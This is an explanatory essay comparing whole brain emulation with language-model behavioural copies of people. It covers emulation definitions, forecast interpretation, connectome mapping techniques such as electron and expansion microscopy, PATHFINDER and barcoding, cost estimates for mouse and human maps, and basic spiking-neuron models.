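# Forecasts for whole brain emulation and for behavioural copies of people, and how well such forecasts have held up

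## The difference between emulating a brain and copying a person's behaviour

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of an entire brain that behaves as the original does because it reproduces the causal processes inside it. Nobody has emulated a human brain, though neuroscientists, philosophers and forecasters have been predicting dates for it for decades. A behavioural copy is a model, now usually a language model, that imitates one person using records of what that person said, wrote, chose or did. Such copies are cheaper to make and already exist. Popular writers use "upload" for both, so readers have to check which one a predicted date refers to.

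Brains work through neurons, cells that collect signals from one another and fire a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when the input is strong enough. One neuron affects the next across a junction called a synapse, and neuroscientists think that lasting changes in synapses underlie learning and memory. A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses that connect them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys progress in five species. Its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists about 300 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, 140,000 in an adult fruit fly, 70 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a human.

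### Matching outputs and matching causes

The report's central distinction, between simulation and emulation, comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it does not necessarily reproduce the causes of those outputs. An emulation produces the same outputs by implementing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

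Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version in symbols. Let a brain's state $x(t)$ change with inputs $I$ by the rule $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and let its outputs be $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model has its own state $X$, update rule $F$ and output function $G$. It simulates the brain if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A well-chosen $G$ can make the model a simulation even when $F$ is nothing like $f$, but not an emulation.

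Taken literally, this standard would probably rule out emulating any brain. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might have done.

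A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the processor and memory but ignores the voltages in the circuits, which works because the logic does not depend on those electrical details. Brain emulation needs a similar cut-off, a level coarser than atoms below which the detail stops mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants placed the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. This was an informed guess, and the 2025 report still treats the question as open.

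Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, use weather forecasting to show why the distinction matters in practice. One model extrapolates from the temperature and rainfall of previous days, while another computes the currents in the atmosphere. Both may well give the same forecast for tomorrow, but Linssen and Koene expect the second, mechanistic model to do better in conditions unlike those on record.

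### The diary and the missing memory

Zanichelli and colleagues make the same point about people. A language model trained on a person's diary learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and stated views, at least on the kinds of subject the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would reach the stored trace of the memory, or report that there was none.

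They attribute this to an information bottleneck: a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. As a rough comparison, the report's website estimates that running a human-scale brain model would take one to three petabytes of memory. A million-word diary takes up about six megabytes, less than a hundred-millionth of that. The raw ratio overstates the gap, since human brains have a great deal in common and a language model already has a lot of general knowledge about people. But that general knowledge doesn't include a particular person's unrecorded childhood memories.

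This is a thought experiment, and a current language model might not behave quite as described. Developers can train a model to indicate when it lacks information, and such a model might answer that it does not remember. The answer would sound like an emulation's report of a forgotten event, but the model would give it whether or not the author remembered, because it has no memory trace of the event. A copy that also had the author's letters, messages and recorded conversations would fabricate less often, but it would still have no information about an event that left no record outside the author's head.

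Even people who insist on these terms use them inconsistently. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, describes language models as "widely successful brain simulation models" in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025). In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he writes that they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Under the report's definition, a model simulates whatever outputs it matches, regardless of its architecture, so the diary model simulates its author's writing and little else about the author.

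### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

To turn the definition into something checkable, Zanichelli and colleagues propose a baseline that they call a minimal brain emulation. A model qualifies if it

- covers approximately all of the brain's neurons,
- takes its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represents the diversity of cell types,
- uses at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without modelling its branches, and
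- runs at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

The report's text counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, but the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

A model can meet all the criteria for a minimal brain emulation and still be a poor likeness of a brain. The criteria concern what goes into the model. Zanichelli and colleagues separately consider its faithfulness, which is how well its predictions match a biological reference. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it leaves many parameters open, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. If those parameters were set badly, a model with perfect wiring could meet the criteria even though its activity resembled no living brain's.

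The website's list also leaves out plasticity rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change with activity, and neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond. Schons prefers a stricter standard, "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds both, along with non-neural cells, neurons modelled in several compartments and a virtual body. The choice of standard affects forecasts because a model with fixed synapses could meet the minimal standard and still be unable to form a new long-term memory.

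Showing that a model is an emulation requires examining its internal workings, because a model can behave convincingly without being one. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly whose body moved under the control of a brain model, and viral posts described it as a fly upload. *The digital sphinx* responded with a deliberately absurd model in which a worm's brain controlled a fly's body. After reinforcement learning (training by reward), it also behaved convincingly. No animal works that way, so the behaviour must have come from the training and the adjustable parameters.

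### Three targets

Forecasts tend to mix three things. A generic emulation reproduces a typical brain of a species, using data on many individuals. A personality-preserving emulation reproduces one individual, including their memories and character. A behavioural copy, which studies of survey answers call a digital twin, uses no brain data. The two kinds of emulation correspond roughly to levels in Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success. Their "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. Their "individual" emulation must be more like the original brain than like any other, and must keep most of its memories and skills.

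Generic emulations and emulations of a particular person both need rules for how the parts of a brain change from moment to moment, and a starting state for those rules to work on. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* likens that state to the weights of an artificial neural network. Researchers can learn the rules from many animals and tissue samples. They can assemble the state for a generic emulation in the same way, but the state for a particular person has to come from that person's brain, whatever its condition. In *Biostasis*, a roadmap for preserving people after legal death, McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024) point out that stroke, dementia or a prolonged death can destroy the structures that hold memories before preservation. Linssen and Koene note that synapses missed during reconstruction could also erase or distort memories, leaving the emulation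 with something like amnesia. A generic emulation with the same gaps might still pass as an ordinary member of its species.

| Target | Data needed | What the builders make | Test that would show success | What a pass would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic emulation | Wiring, cell properties and activity recordings, pooled from many individuals | A running model of a typical brain of the species | Neural activity, behaviour and learning fall within the species' normal range, including after disturbances and over long periods | That the model holds any particular individual's memories or character |
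| Personality-preserving emulation | A scan of one person's brain fine enough to capture what stores memories, plus general rules for how neurons behave | A running model of that person's brain | Activity and behaviour resemble the original more than anyone else; the model recalls checkable events that appear in no record its builders had | That the memories and traits nobody tested also survived |
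| Behavioural copy | Writing, interviews, survey answers, recorded choices | A model that predicts or imitates the person's responses | Its answers match the person's own on questions held back from the builders | That it works by the same causes, or would still match in situations unlike the records |

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a usable test for a simulated worm. The model should respond as the real worm would when poked or exposed to light, and it should keep acting like a worm over time without accumulating errors. Tests for a particular person are harder to design. Linssen and Koene want to measure network activity, give standard psychological tests and ask about personal memories, scoring the emulation by how closely it matches the original person. An emulation of someone with dyslexia, for example, should have dyslexia. Because uploading might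 itself change someone's personality and desires, they say testing should begin immediately after the procedure. They regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

Questions about memories best distinguish a personality-preserving emulation from a behavioural copy. Each question must concern an event that a witness, such as a sibling, can confirm and that left no trace in the material the builders used. A behavioural copy might guess correctly about one or two such events, but it is very unlikely to do so about fifty.

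No behavioural test settles whether a model has conscious experience, or whether an emulation of someone would be that person. Sandberg and Bostrom give each question its own success criterion but do not examine either.

### How a forecast states a date

Suppose a forecaster predicts when someone will first emulate a whole mouse brain, and gives a median of 2060, a 10th percentile of 2040 and a 90th percentile of 2120. The median is the date by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have happened. She gives it a 10% chance of happening by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2120, so her 80% range runs from 2040 to 2120, and the last 10% covers later dates and never. The range extends much further after the median than before it, which is reasonable for a technology that might stall. The median alone therefore leaves out most of what she believes. If 2060 passes without an emulated mouse brain, she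 won't have been wrong in any strong sense, since she gave that outcome even odds, and judging her as a forecaster would take many forecasts.

Surveys usually report the median answer, which may not match any respondent's opinion. For example, if half of a group answer 2040 and the other half 2150, the median is normally calculated as 2095.

Resolution criteria state what must happen for a forecast to count as correct. For a mouse emulation, they might require a published model that includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons, takes its wiring from a synapse-level connectome, and predicts recorded brain activity to a stated accuracy. Each condition affects the forecast date, and raising 90% to 95% could delay it. Dropping the accuracy condition would let a badly tuned model count, and dropping the connectome condition would admit a pure simulation, whose wiring isn't taken from a connectome.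 Some published dates have a narrower meaning, such as those in the 2008 roadmap, which mark the earliest point at which the resources for an emulation would exist at a given price.

### One word, three dates

People usually ask when the first human upload will exist. Sandberg and Bostrom record "uploading" as an informal name for whole brain emulation, and Linssen and Koene use it for the process of scanning a brain and running the resulting model. Neither usage specifies how much of the individual has to survive.

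If a behavioural copy counts as emulation, it has already been achieved. Schons wrote in 2025 that language models given enough of a person's writing, speech or behaviour excel at imitating that person, though how closely they do so has to be measured. In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report, put human brain emulation "a few decades away". This seems to refer to a generic emulation, one that need not preserve a particular person's memories, because the article is about brain function and doesn't mention keeping anyone's memories.

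A personality-preserving emulation could hardly come sooner than that, because a model that reproduced one person would also have to do what human brains in general do. No one knows how much later it would come. Schons calls the accuracy that an identity-preserving model would need "absolutely unclear", and without knowing the required accuracy, a forecaster cannot say when technology will reach it. The gap might be short if the first human emulation came from a single donor's brain and the scan happened to capture enough detail, but it might also be very long.

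Even careful writers can define whole brain emulation (WBE) in terms of behaviour. In an interview with Randal Koene, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defined "WBE" for its questions as Sandberg and Bostrom's "social role-fit emulation". That criterion requires a model to fill some human role, such as a job, and in the limiting case to answer so well that people who know the original cannot tell the two apart. Apart from the word "emulation", the criterion is purely behavioural, and a good enough language model could meet the behavioural part without anyone scanning a brain.

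The fly video caused the same confusion on a smaller scale. Eon had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* lists what neuroscientists wanted to see before accepting the word "upload": known signatures of working memory in the model's activity, an explanation of how the brain model controlled a body with no apparent model of the nerve cord in between, and the data. A video can't provide this evidence of an emulation because it shows only behaviour. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for careful definitions, with success criteria and validation metrics for each goal.

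## Mapping a brain's wiring and what it would cost at human scale

Both kinds of emulation need a connectome, a map of the brain's wiring, and researchers can only make one by destroying the brain. They fix the tissue, slice or swell it, photograph it at very high magnification, trace the neurons with software, and then correct the software's mistakes by hand. That last step, proofreading, has cost far more than all the others. Published cost estimates for a human connectome range from under $1 billion to $59 trillion, mostly because forecasters disagree about how much proofreading people will still have to do.

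### From living tissue to a wiring diagram

As the animal dies, technicians flush its brain with chemicals that preserve its structure. They then remove the brain and cut it into slabs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, slabs about 1 mm thick work reliably, but cutting them smoothly gets harder as brains get bigger.

Mapping a brain's wiring requires extremely fine images. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the gap between its two sides is 20 to 30 nanometres. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. Researchers mapping connectomes therefore aim for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres.

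Electron microscopes resolve far finer detail. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out, and cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Some machines instead photograph the face of a block, shave off a thin layer and photograph the new face. The fastest microscopes scan with 91 beams and can collect 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they average 100 to 200 million after allowing for downtime and sample changes.

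Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians embed it in a gel that swells in water, moving neighbouring structures far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. Routine protocols stretch tissue 4- to 16-fold in each direction. A 16-fold stretch increases volume about 4,100 times, which would turn a 1.2-litre human brain into roughly five cubic metres of gel.

Software then aligns the images and decides which voxels belong to the same neuron. Even a low error rate can break a long axon many times. A millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so a program that loses the axon once in 50,000 images will break it about once per millimetre. Some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. Proofreaders look for splits, where the software has mistakenly cut one neuron into pieces, and merges, where it has joined two neurons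 into one.

### Electron microscopes against expanded tissue

Zanichelli and colleagues collected the figures in the table. LICONN is an expansion method for tracing every neuron in a piece of tissue, and ExA-SPIM is a fast light microscope for expanded brains.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Finer than mapping requires; the physical limit is 0.23 nm | About 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth with LICONN |
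| Sustained speed | 100–200 million voxels a second on a 91-beam machine | 17 million with LICONN; 946 million with ExA-SPIM, but too coarsely to trace every neuron |
| Molecular information | Very little | More than 20 proteins in one specimen, through repeated rounds of staining |
| Price of a microscope | $0.5–10 million | $175,000–250,000 for ExA-SPIM |
| Scale of dense mapping so far | Whole fly brains and 1 mm³ of mouse cortex | About 0.001 mm³ of mouse cortex with LICONN |

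Electron microscopy has produced nearly every synapse-level map. Its images show that a synapse is present and how big it is, but they reveal little about which transmitter it uses or which receptors it has. A modeller needs that information to estimate what the synapse does. Expanded tissue can take fluorescent labels for these molecules, but each extra round of staining requires imaging the same tissue again.

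Nobody has yet demonstrated LICONN's detail at ExA-SPIM's speed, so any price that relies on both of these light-microscopy methods from the table is a projection. ExA-SPIM resolved about 250 nanometres sideways in tissue expanded fourfold. In tissue expanded sixteenfold, the same optics would resolve about 60 nanometres sideways and 190 in depth, which is still three or four times coarser than LICONN. Engineers are working on a better lens.

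A third route uses X-rays. SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific collaboration, plans to image an entire human brain this way at 300 nanometres. The images would show where cells lie and where the long pathways run, but not the synapses, so they would not provide a human connectome.

### What neuroscientists have mapped

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They traced its neurons by hand and combined images from several animals. Other groups have since mapped about ten individual worms, covering both sexes and several stages of development.

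Researchers did not finish mapping an adult fruit fly's brain until the 2020s. FlyWire, a consortium of laboratories and volunteer proofreaders, published a map of a female's brain with 139,255 proofread neurons in October 2024. In September 2026, The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reported that the Janelia Research Campus and Google had completed a male map after about four years' work. A comparison of the two found 289 neurons only in the male and 71 only in the female. With so few flies mapped, researchers can't yet say how much wiring normally varies between individuals, which matters for copying a particular brain.

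Several teams have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish at synaptic resolution. Proofreading was unfinished when Schons wrote his 2026 essay, and he expected one full map to be finished that year.

Mammals are much further behind. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain in the 2025 report is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from MICrONS, a US-funded project. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has marked 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons. The human equivalent is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex removed during epilepsy surgery, about 0.00007% of a brain. Its data filled 1.4 petabytes. It contains around 16,000 cells, 104 of which were fully proofread in the original release. In headlines, a "map" of mouse or human cortex usually means a volume that microscopes have imaged and software has traced,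 but people have checked only a small part of it.

The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen sharply in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, counting everything from tissue preparation to proofreading, and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a brain the size of a fly's would cost about $14 million. Schons expects further small maps to cost a few hundred thousand dollars each once software does the proofreading, which would be a dollar or two per neuron.

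### Why a mouse neuron costs more than a fly neuron

Schons's figures put the time to proofread a fly neuron at 20 to 30 minutes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) supports this range, estimating that the FlyWire project took 33 person-years of proofreading, or about 28 minutes per neuron if a working year is 2,000 hours.

A pyramidal cell in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours to proofread, roughly a hundred times as long, because it is much larger, branches far more, and has a thin axon that gives the software many more chances to make mistakes. At $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders, that comes to $400. Customers of reconstruction services pay $500 to $1,000 per cell, and even that usually covers only the nearby branches of the axon, not those that run to distant parts of the brain.

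Multiplying $400 by the mouse's 70 million neurons gives $28 billion, but this is probably too high, because pyramidal cells are among the hardest to trace. Most neurons in a mammal's brain are small cells in the cerebellum, which holds 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons.

Expert reviewers spent only about three and a half hours per neuron on the human sample, but they were mostly correcting fragments, because the sample was a slab 170 micrometres thick and its edges cut through many of the connections. At $10 an hour, reviewing a whole human brain would cost $3 trillion at three and a half hours per neuron and $34 trillion at 40 hours. Neither figure is a good forecast, but the gap between them shows how much an estimate depends on which neurons the forecaster starts from and how much of each one is traced.

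### The 2023 estimate for a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, published an estimate for mapping the wiring of a whole mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. E11 Bio's adaptation of the estimate (2024) adds $400 million a year for two years of alignment and automated tracing.

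Proofreading would cost $100–300 for each of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. Mineault and colleagues estimate the labour at 300,000 to a million person-years. Nobody would have funded a mouse connectome on these numbers, and Schons recalls finding the idea of brain emulation absurd when he read them. He has since changed his mind, and now sees a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million because of expansion microscopy, a Google program called PATHFINDER and protein barcodes developed by the nonprofit E11 Bio.

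### PATHFINDER

In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program for assembling fragments of neurons. Earlier programs mostly used local information to decide whether two fragments belonged together. PATHFINDER generates many possible assemblies, and a second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people have checked, scores how closely each one's shape matches a real neuron's. It rejects assemblies whose branching or curvature looks wrong, the kind of mistake human proofreaders used to catch.

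Its developers tested it on the axons in a volume of mouse cortex. They report about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier methods and up to 84 times the proofreading throughput previously estimated for a whole mouse brain. Schons puts the speed at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 mm³ would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 working years. Dividing Wellcome's lower figure of 300,000 person-years by 84 gives a similar result, about 3,600 years, so the hours are presumably for human checking. At $10 an hour, they would cost $74 million, compared with the billions Wellcome had allowed.

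So PATHFINDER could make mouse proofreading affordable without eliminating it. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the test images were of high quality and that nobody had yet shown the same gain on other datasets or kinds of microscope. Missing sections and poor alignment cause many tracing errors, and a project covering 500 mm³ will have more of both than a carefully chosen sample.

Later work suggests that the problem has shrunk but remains. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, September 2025) called manual annotation the current bottleneck. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) still described proofreading as the rate-limiting step. The team also released 716,485 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, so that other groups can train and compare programs on the same data. *Probe-EM* (July 2026) reported cutting manual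 proofreading time by 33.4%, which suggests that not every group has an 84-fold improvement that works on its own images.

Google has kept improving its program. According to 4o4-ai's *ai generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, a second-hand summary of a Google Research post, using artificially generated neurons would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain, about 4% of the 3,700 person-years.

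### Barcodes that tell neurons apart

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, is meant to make tracing easier by giving each neuron a label. Viruses carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. Technicians expand the tissue about fivefold and stain for the proteins over several rounds. If an axon disappears at a damaged section and reappears further on, software can match the two pieces by their protein combination.

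Older methods coloured neurons with fluorescent proteins and could distinguish at most a few hundred hues. Eighteen proteins that are each present or absent allow $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, combinations. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that its labels are more than 750 times as diverse as those of earlier colour methods. Neurons in a whole brain would still have to share labels, but two cells with the same label cause confusion only where they come close together. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million of the human brain's 80-odd billion neurons would share a label with a neuron they connect to, and position could resolve some of those cases.

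In the published demonstration, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour, and the barcodes made it possible to match pieces of neurons across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. The demonstration covered about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* describes the result as a reconstruction of "a sparse set of neurons". E11 has released the data, code and DNA for making the barcodes, so other laboratories can test the method.

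Delivering the barcode genes to neurons looks like the hardest remaining problem. A whole-brain map needs barcodes in nearly every neuron, spread evenly down to the tips of its axon, but one of the better viruses that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20% of brain cells. A human map would also require putting the genes into a person's brain while they were alive, since dead neurons can't make proteins, so the method can't be used on brains already in storage.

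A different kind of barcode removes the need for tracing. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes how Boxuan Zhao's group at the University of Illinois tags neurons with RNA, isolates their synapses, and sequences the RNA to identify which two tags meet at each synapse. The group has mapped more than 1,000 neurons in one mouse circuit this way, and Zhao says mapping the whole mouse brain is an eventual goal. Sequencing lists the connections without recording the neurons' shapes, so an emulation that required those shapes would still need imaging.

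### How solid is the $100 million mouse?

The estimate of $100 million and five years for a mouse connectome seems to come from E11 Bio. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 expects to deliver one with partners at that cost and in that time "once these tools are complete". The five years therefore start when the technology works, and no one has yet shown it working across a whole brain.

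A $100 million budget would also be tight. If checking PATHFINDER's output costs $74 million, only $26 million remains for everything else, and Wellcome expected electron imaging alone to cost $200–300 million. The project would need cheap light microscopes and software that requires less human checking than PATHFINDER. Schons is less optimistic later in the same essay. He estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, assuming proofreading becomes "basically automated". I trust that range more than the round $100 million, though it rests on the same assumption.

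### BRAIN CONNECTS

The main public effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. The programme could meet the second target before anyone finishes the diagram.

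A $33 million collaboration led by Harvard that includes Google set out to image and proofread 10 mm³ of mouse hippocampus. Another project, led by the Allen Institute, aims to use two 91-beam microscopes to image up to 10 mm³ of a loop connecting the cortex with deeper regions. At 10 mm³, each volume would be about 2% of a mouse brain and ten times the size of the MICrONS volume. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, about twice as many as Wellcome assumed.

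Changes in NIH priorities in early 2025 seem to have disrupted the Harvard project, although its technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH money. Even if the project reaches its imaging target by the 2028 deadline, two years away, the data could still need years of checking, as the MICrONS volume did.

### Four prices for a human brain

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but they are less densely packed, so its volume is about 2,400 to 2,600 times as large. Forecasters who scale up by volume therefore get prices about twice as high as those who scale up by neuron count. The other differences between forecasts are much larger.

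| Estimate | How it works | Who proofreads | What does the imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20–59 trillion (Mineault and colleagues) | Wellcome's mouse budget, scaled by volume | People, at 2023 productivity | Electron microscopes |
| About $100 billion (Schons) | A mouse map costing a few hundred million dollars or less, times about 1,000 | Almost entirely software | Microscopes and storage at current prices |
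| $3–4 billion (microscopes only) | Microscope-years, worked out below | Software, at no cost | Cheap light microscopes with LICONN's detail and ExA-SPIM's speed |
| Under $1 billion (Mineault and colleagues, as a possibility) | Price per cubic centimetre, times brain volume | Barcodes make people unnecessary | Light microscopes that read barcodes in very few rounds |

Mineault and colleagues present the first figure, which is in the trillions of dollars, as a straightforward extrapolation and compare it to about two years of US GDP. More than 97% of Wellcome's budget was for proofreading, so most of this estimate is wages. Leaving out proofreading and scaling up only Wellcome's $200–300 million for imaging gives $520–780 billion.

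Scaling the same imaging budget by number of neurons instead of volume lowers it to about $250–370 billion. A somewhat lower starting cost for the mouse explains the rest of the gap to Schons's estimate of $100 billion. At PATHFINDER's rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, proofreading a human brain would take 18 billion hours, which would cost about $180 billion at $10 an hour. For $100 billion to cover the whole map, software would have to be at least several times better than PATHFINDER.

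*The few billion.* This estimate comes from asking how long one microscope would need. At 10-nanometre resolution a 1,200 cm³ brain contains $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ voxels. A 91-beam electron microscope averaging 200 million voxels a second would take

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{21}}{2 \times 10^{8}} = 6 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ years.}$$

Imaging a human brain would take 38,000 electron microscopes if each lasted five years. Zanichelli and colleagues give a price of $0.5–10 million to buy each one and a similar amount to maintain it over three to five years, so the total would be between $38 billion and $760 billion. A price near $100 billion is therefore towards the optimistic end of the range.

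LICONN as demonstrated is slower still. It imaged 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 mm³ a year, so a human brain would take around 900,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM collects voxels 56 times as fast, and if an instrument could match that rate at LICONN's level of detail, the total would drop to 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would then take 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $2.8–4 billion at $175,000–250,000 each. Finishing in four years would take a quarter as many, for $0.7–1 billion.

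The saving over electron microscopy assumes much cheaper instruments and a twelvefold cut in microscope-years, and that cut depends on an instrument nobody has built. The estimate also covers only the microscopes. Three rounds of staining would triple the imaging, and more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue would need preparing. The estimate also omits storage. The raw images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, while the world's total available storage in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. The best compression methods shrink such data 128-fold, to about 19 exabytes, which would cost $4.5 billion a year to keep in a commercial cloud at $20 per terabyte per month. A few billion dollars is therefore a reasonable guess for the microscopes but too low for a finished map.

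The lowest figure for a human map, under $1 billion, comes from the same 2024 review as the highest. Mineault and colleagues, who include Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, cite an estimate that a mouse map would cost $7 million, after an initial outlay of $10 million, if barcodes eliminated proofreading. That estimate assumes imaging every spot about 100 times to read the barcodes. Better lasers and labels might reduce this to three rounds and cut imaging costs another twentyfold. The price would then fall below $1 million per cubic centimetre, and a human brain has a volume of about 1,300 cubic centimetres. They suggest that a human map for under $1 billion could be possible in less than ten years, but say it "remains to be seen" whether barcodes can work as well as the calculation assumes.

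The number of microscopes needed also depends on resolution. Mineault and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes within a decade would take 50,000 of them, or 500,000 microscope-years. That is more than twice the 190,000 microscope-years above, largely because they assume 3-nanometre pixels. If emulation needs finer detail than 10 nanometres, all the cheaper estimates would rise.

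A generic emulation might need only one human map, but personality-preserving emulations need one per person, so the relevant price for them is that of mapping each brain after the first, which Schons puts in the tens of billions. A laboratory that ruins a slab of mouse cortex can start again with another mouse, but a particular person has only one brain, so the mapping has to succeed the first time.

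### What a billion-dollar project would require

Schons estimates that for a whole-brain map to cost $1 billion, the cost per neuron must be about $10 for a mouse and $0.01 for a human, including every step from tissue preparation to the finished map. Recent small-animal projects cost about $100 per neuron.

If imaging were free, a budget of $10 per neuron for the mouse would pay for an hour of proofreading at $10 an hour. That budget is plausible, since PATHFINDER's speed implies an average of about six minutes per neuron. One cent per neuron would pay for less than four seconds, so people could check only a small sample of the neurons, and the software would have to get nearly all the rest right on its own.

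## Turning a wiring map into a working brain model

A connectome is a static map of a brain's wiring. To turn it into a working model, a modeller has to add an equation for how each neuron responds to its inputs, a value for every quantity in that equation and, if the model is to learn, rules for how its synapses change. Microscope images supply few of these. Modellers can measure the missing values, borrow them from other experiments, or adjust them until the model behaves like the animal. But many different combinations of values can produce the same behaviour, and models that use them may behave differently when conditions change.

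### One neuron as an equation

The usual starting point is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Inputs push its voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards a resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and starts again from rest. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled an entire fly brain with neurons of this kind:

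$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, and $g_i$ is the input still acting on it from recent spikes. Whenever a neuron $j$ that connects to neuron $i$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by $w_{ji} = s_j \, n_{ji} \, W$.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the fly model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_{\text{rest}}$ | Voltage the neuron drifts back to, and restarts from after a spike | −52 mV | Earlier fly studies |
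| $V_{\text{threshold}}$ | Voltage at which it fires | −45 mV | Earlier fly studies |
| $T$ | Time constant of the leak | 20 ms | Earlier fly studies |
| $\tau$ | Time constant with which the input from a spike fades | 5 ms | Earlier studies |
| Refractory period | Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms | Earlier studies |
| Delay | Time for a spike to affect the next neuron | 1.8 ms | Earlier studies |
| $n_{ji}$ | Number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ | Varies | Connectome |
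| $s_j$ | +1 if $j$ excites, −1 if it inhibits | Varies | Software's guess at the neurotransmitter |
| $W$ | Effect of a single synapse | 0.275 mV | Chosen to fit |

Only the synapse counts come straight from the wiring map. Every neuron shares the same constants, although real neurons differ.

Suppose neuron A excites neuron B through 100 synapses, and A fires once. B's input jumps by 27.5 mV but fades within milliseconds. B's voltage responds slowly, so it rises by only about 4.3 mV, and B doesn't fire because it needs a rise of 7 mV. If each synapse were twice as strong, B's voltage would be on course to rise by 8.7 mV, and B would fire after about 4 ms. If A were inhibitory, the same 100 synapses would lower B's voltage. A wiring diagram that recorded only which neurons connect, and through how many synapses, would be identical in all three cases.

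Recording B might not settle the matter either. If every synapse onto B were half as strong, and the gap between B's resting voltage and its threshold were half as large, B would fire at exactly the same moments. An experimenter who only watches B can't tell the two versions apart, but injecting a known current would distinguish them, because the version with the smaller gap needs less current to fire.

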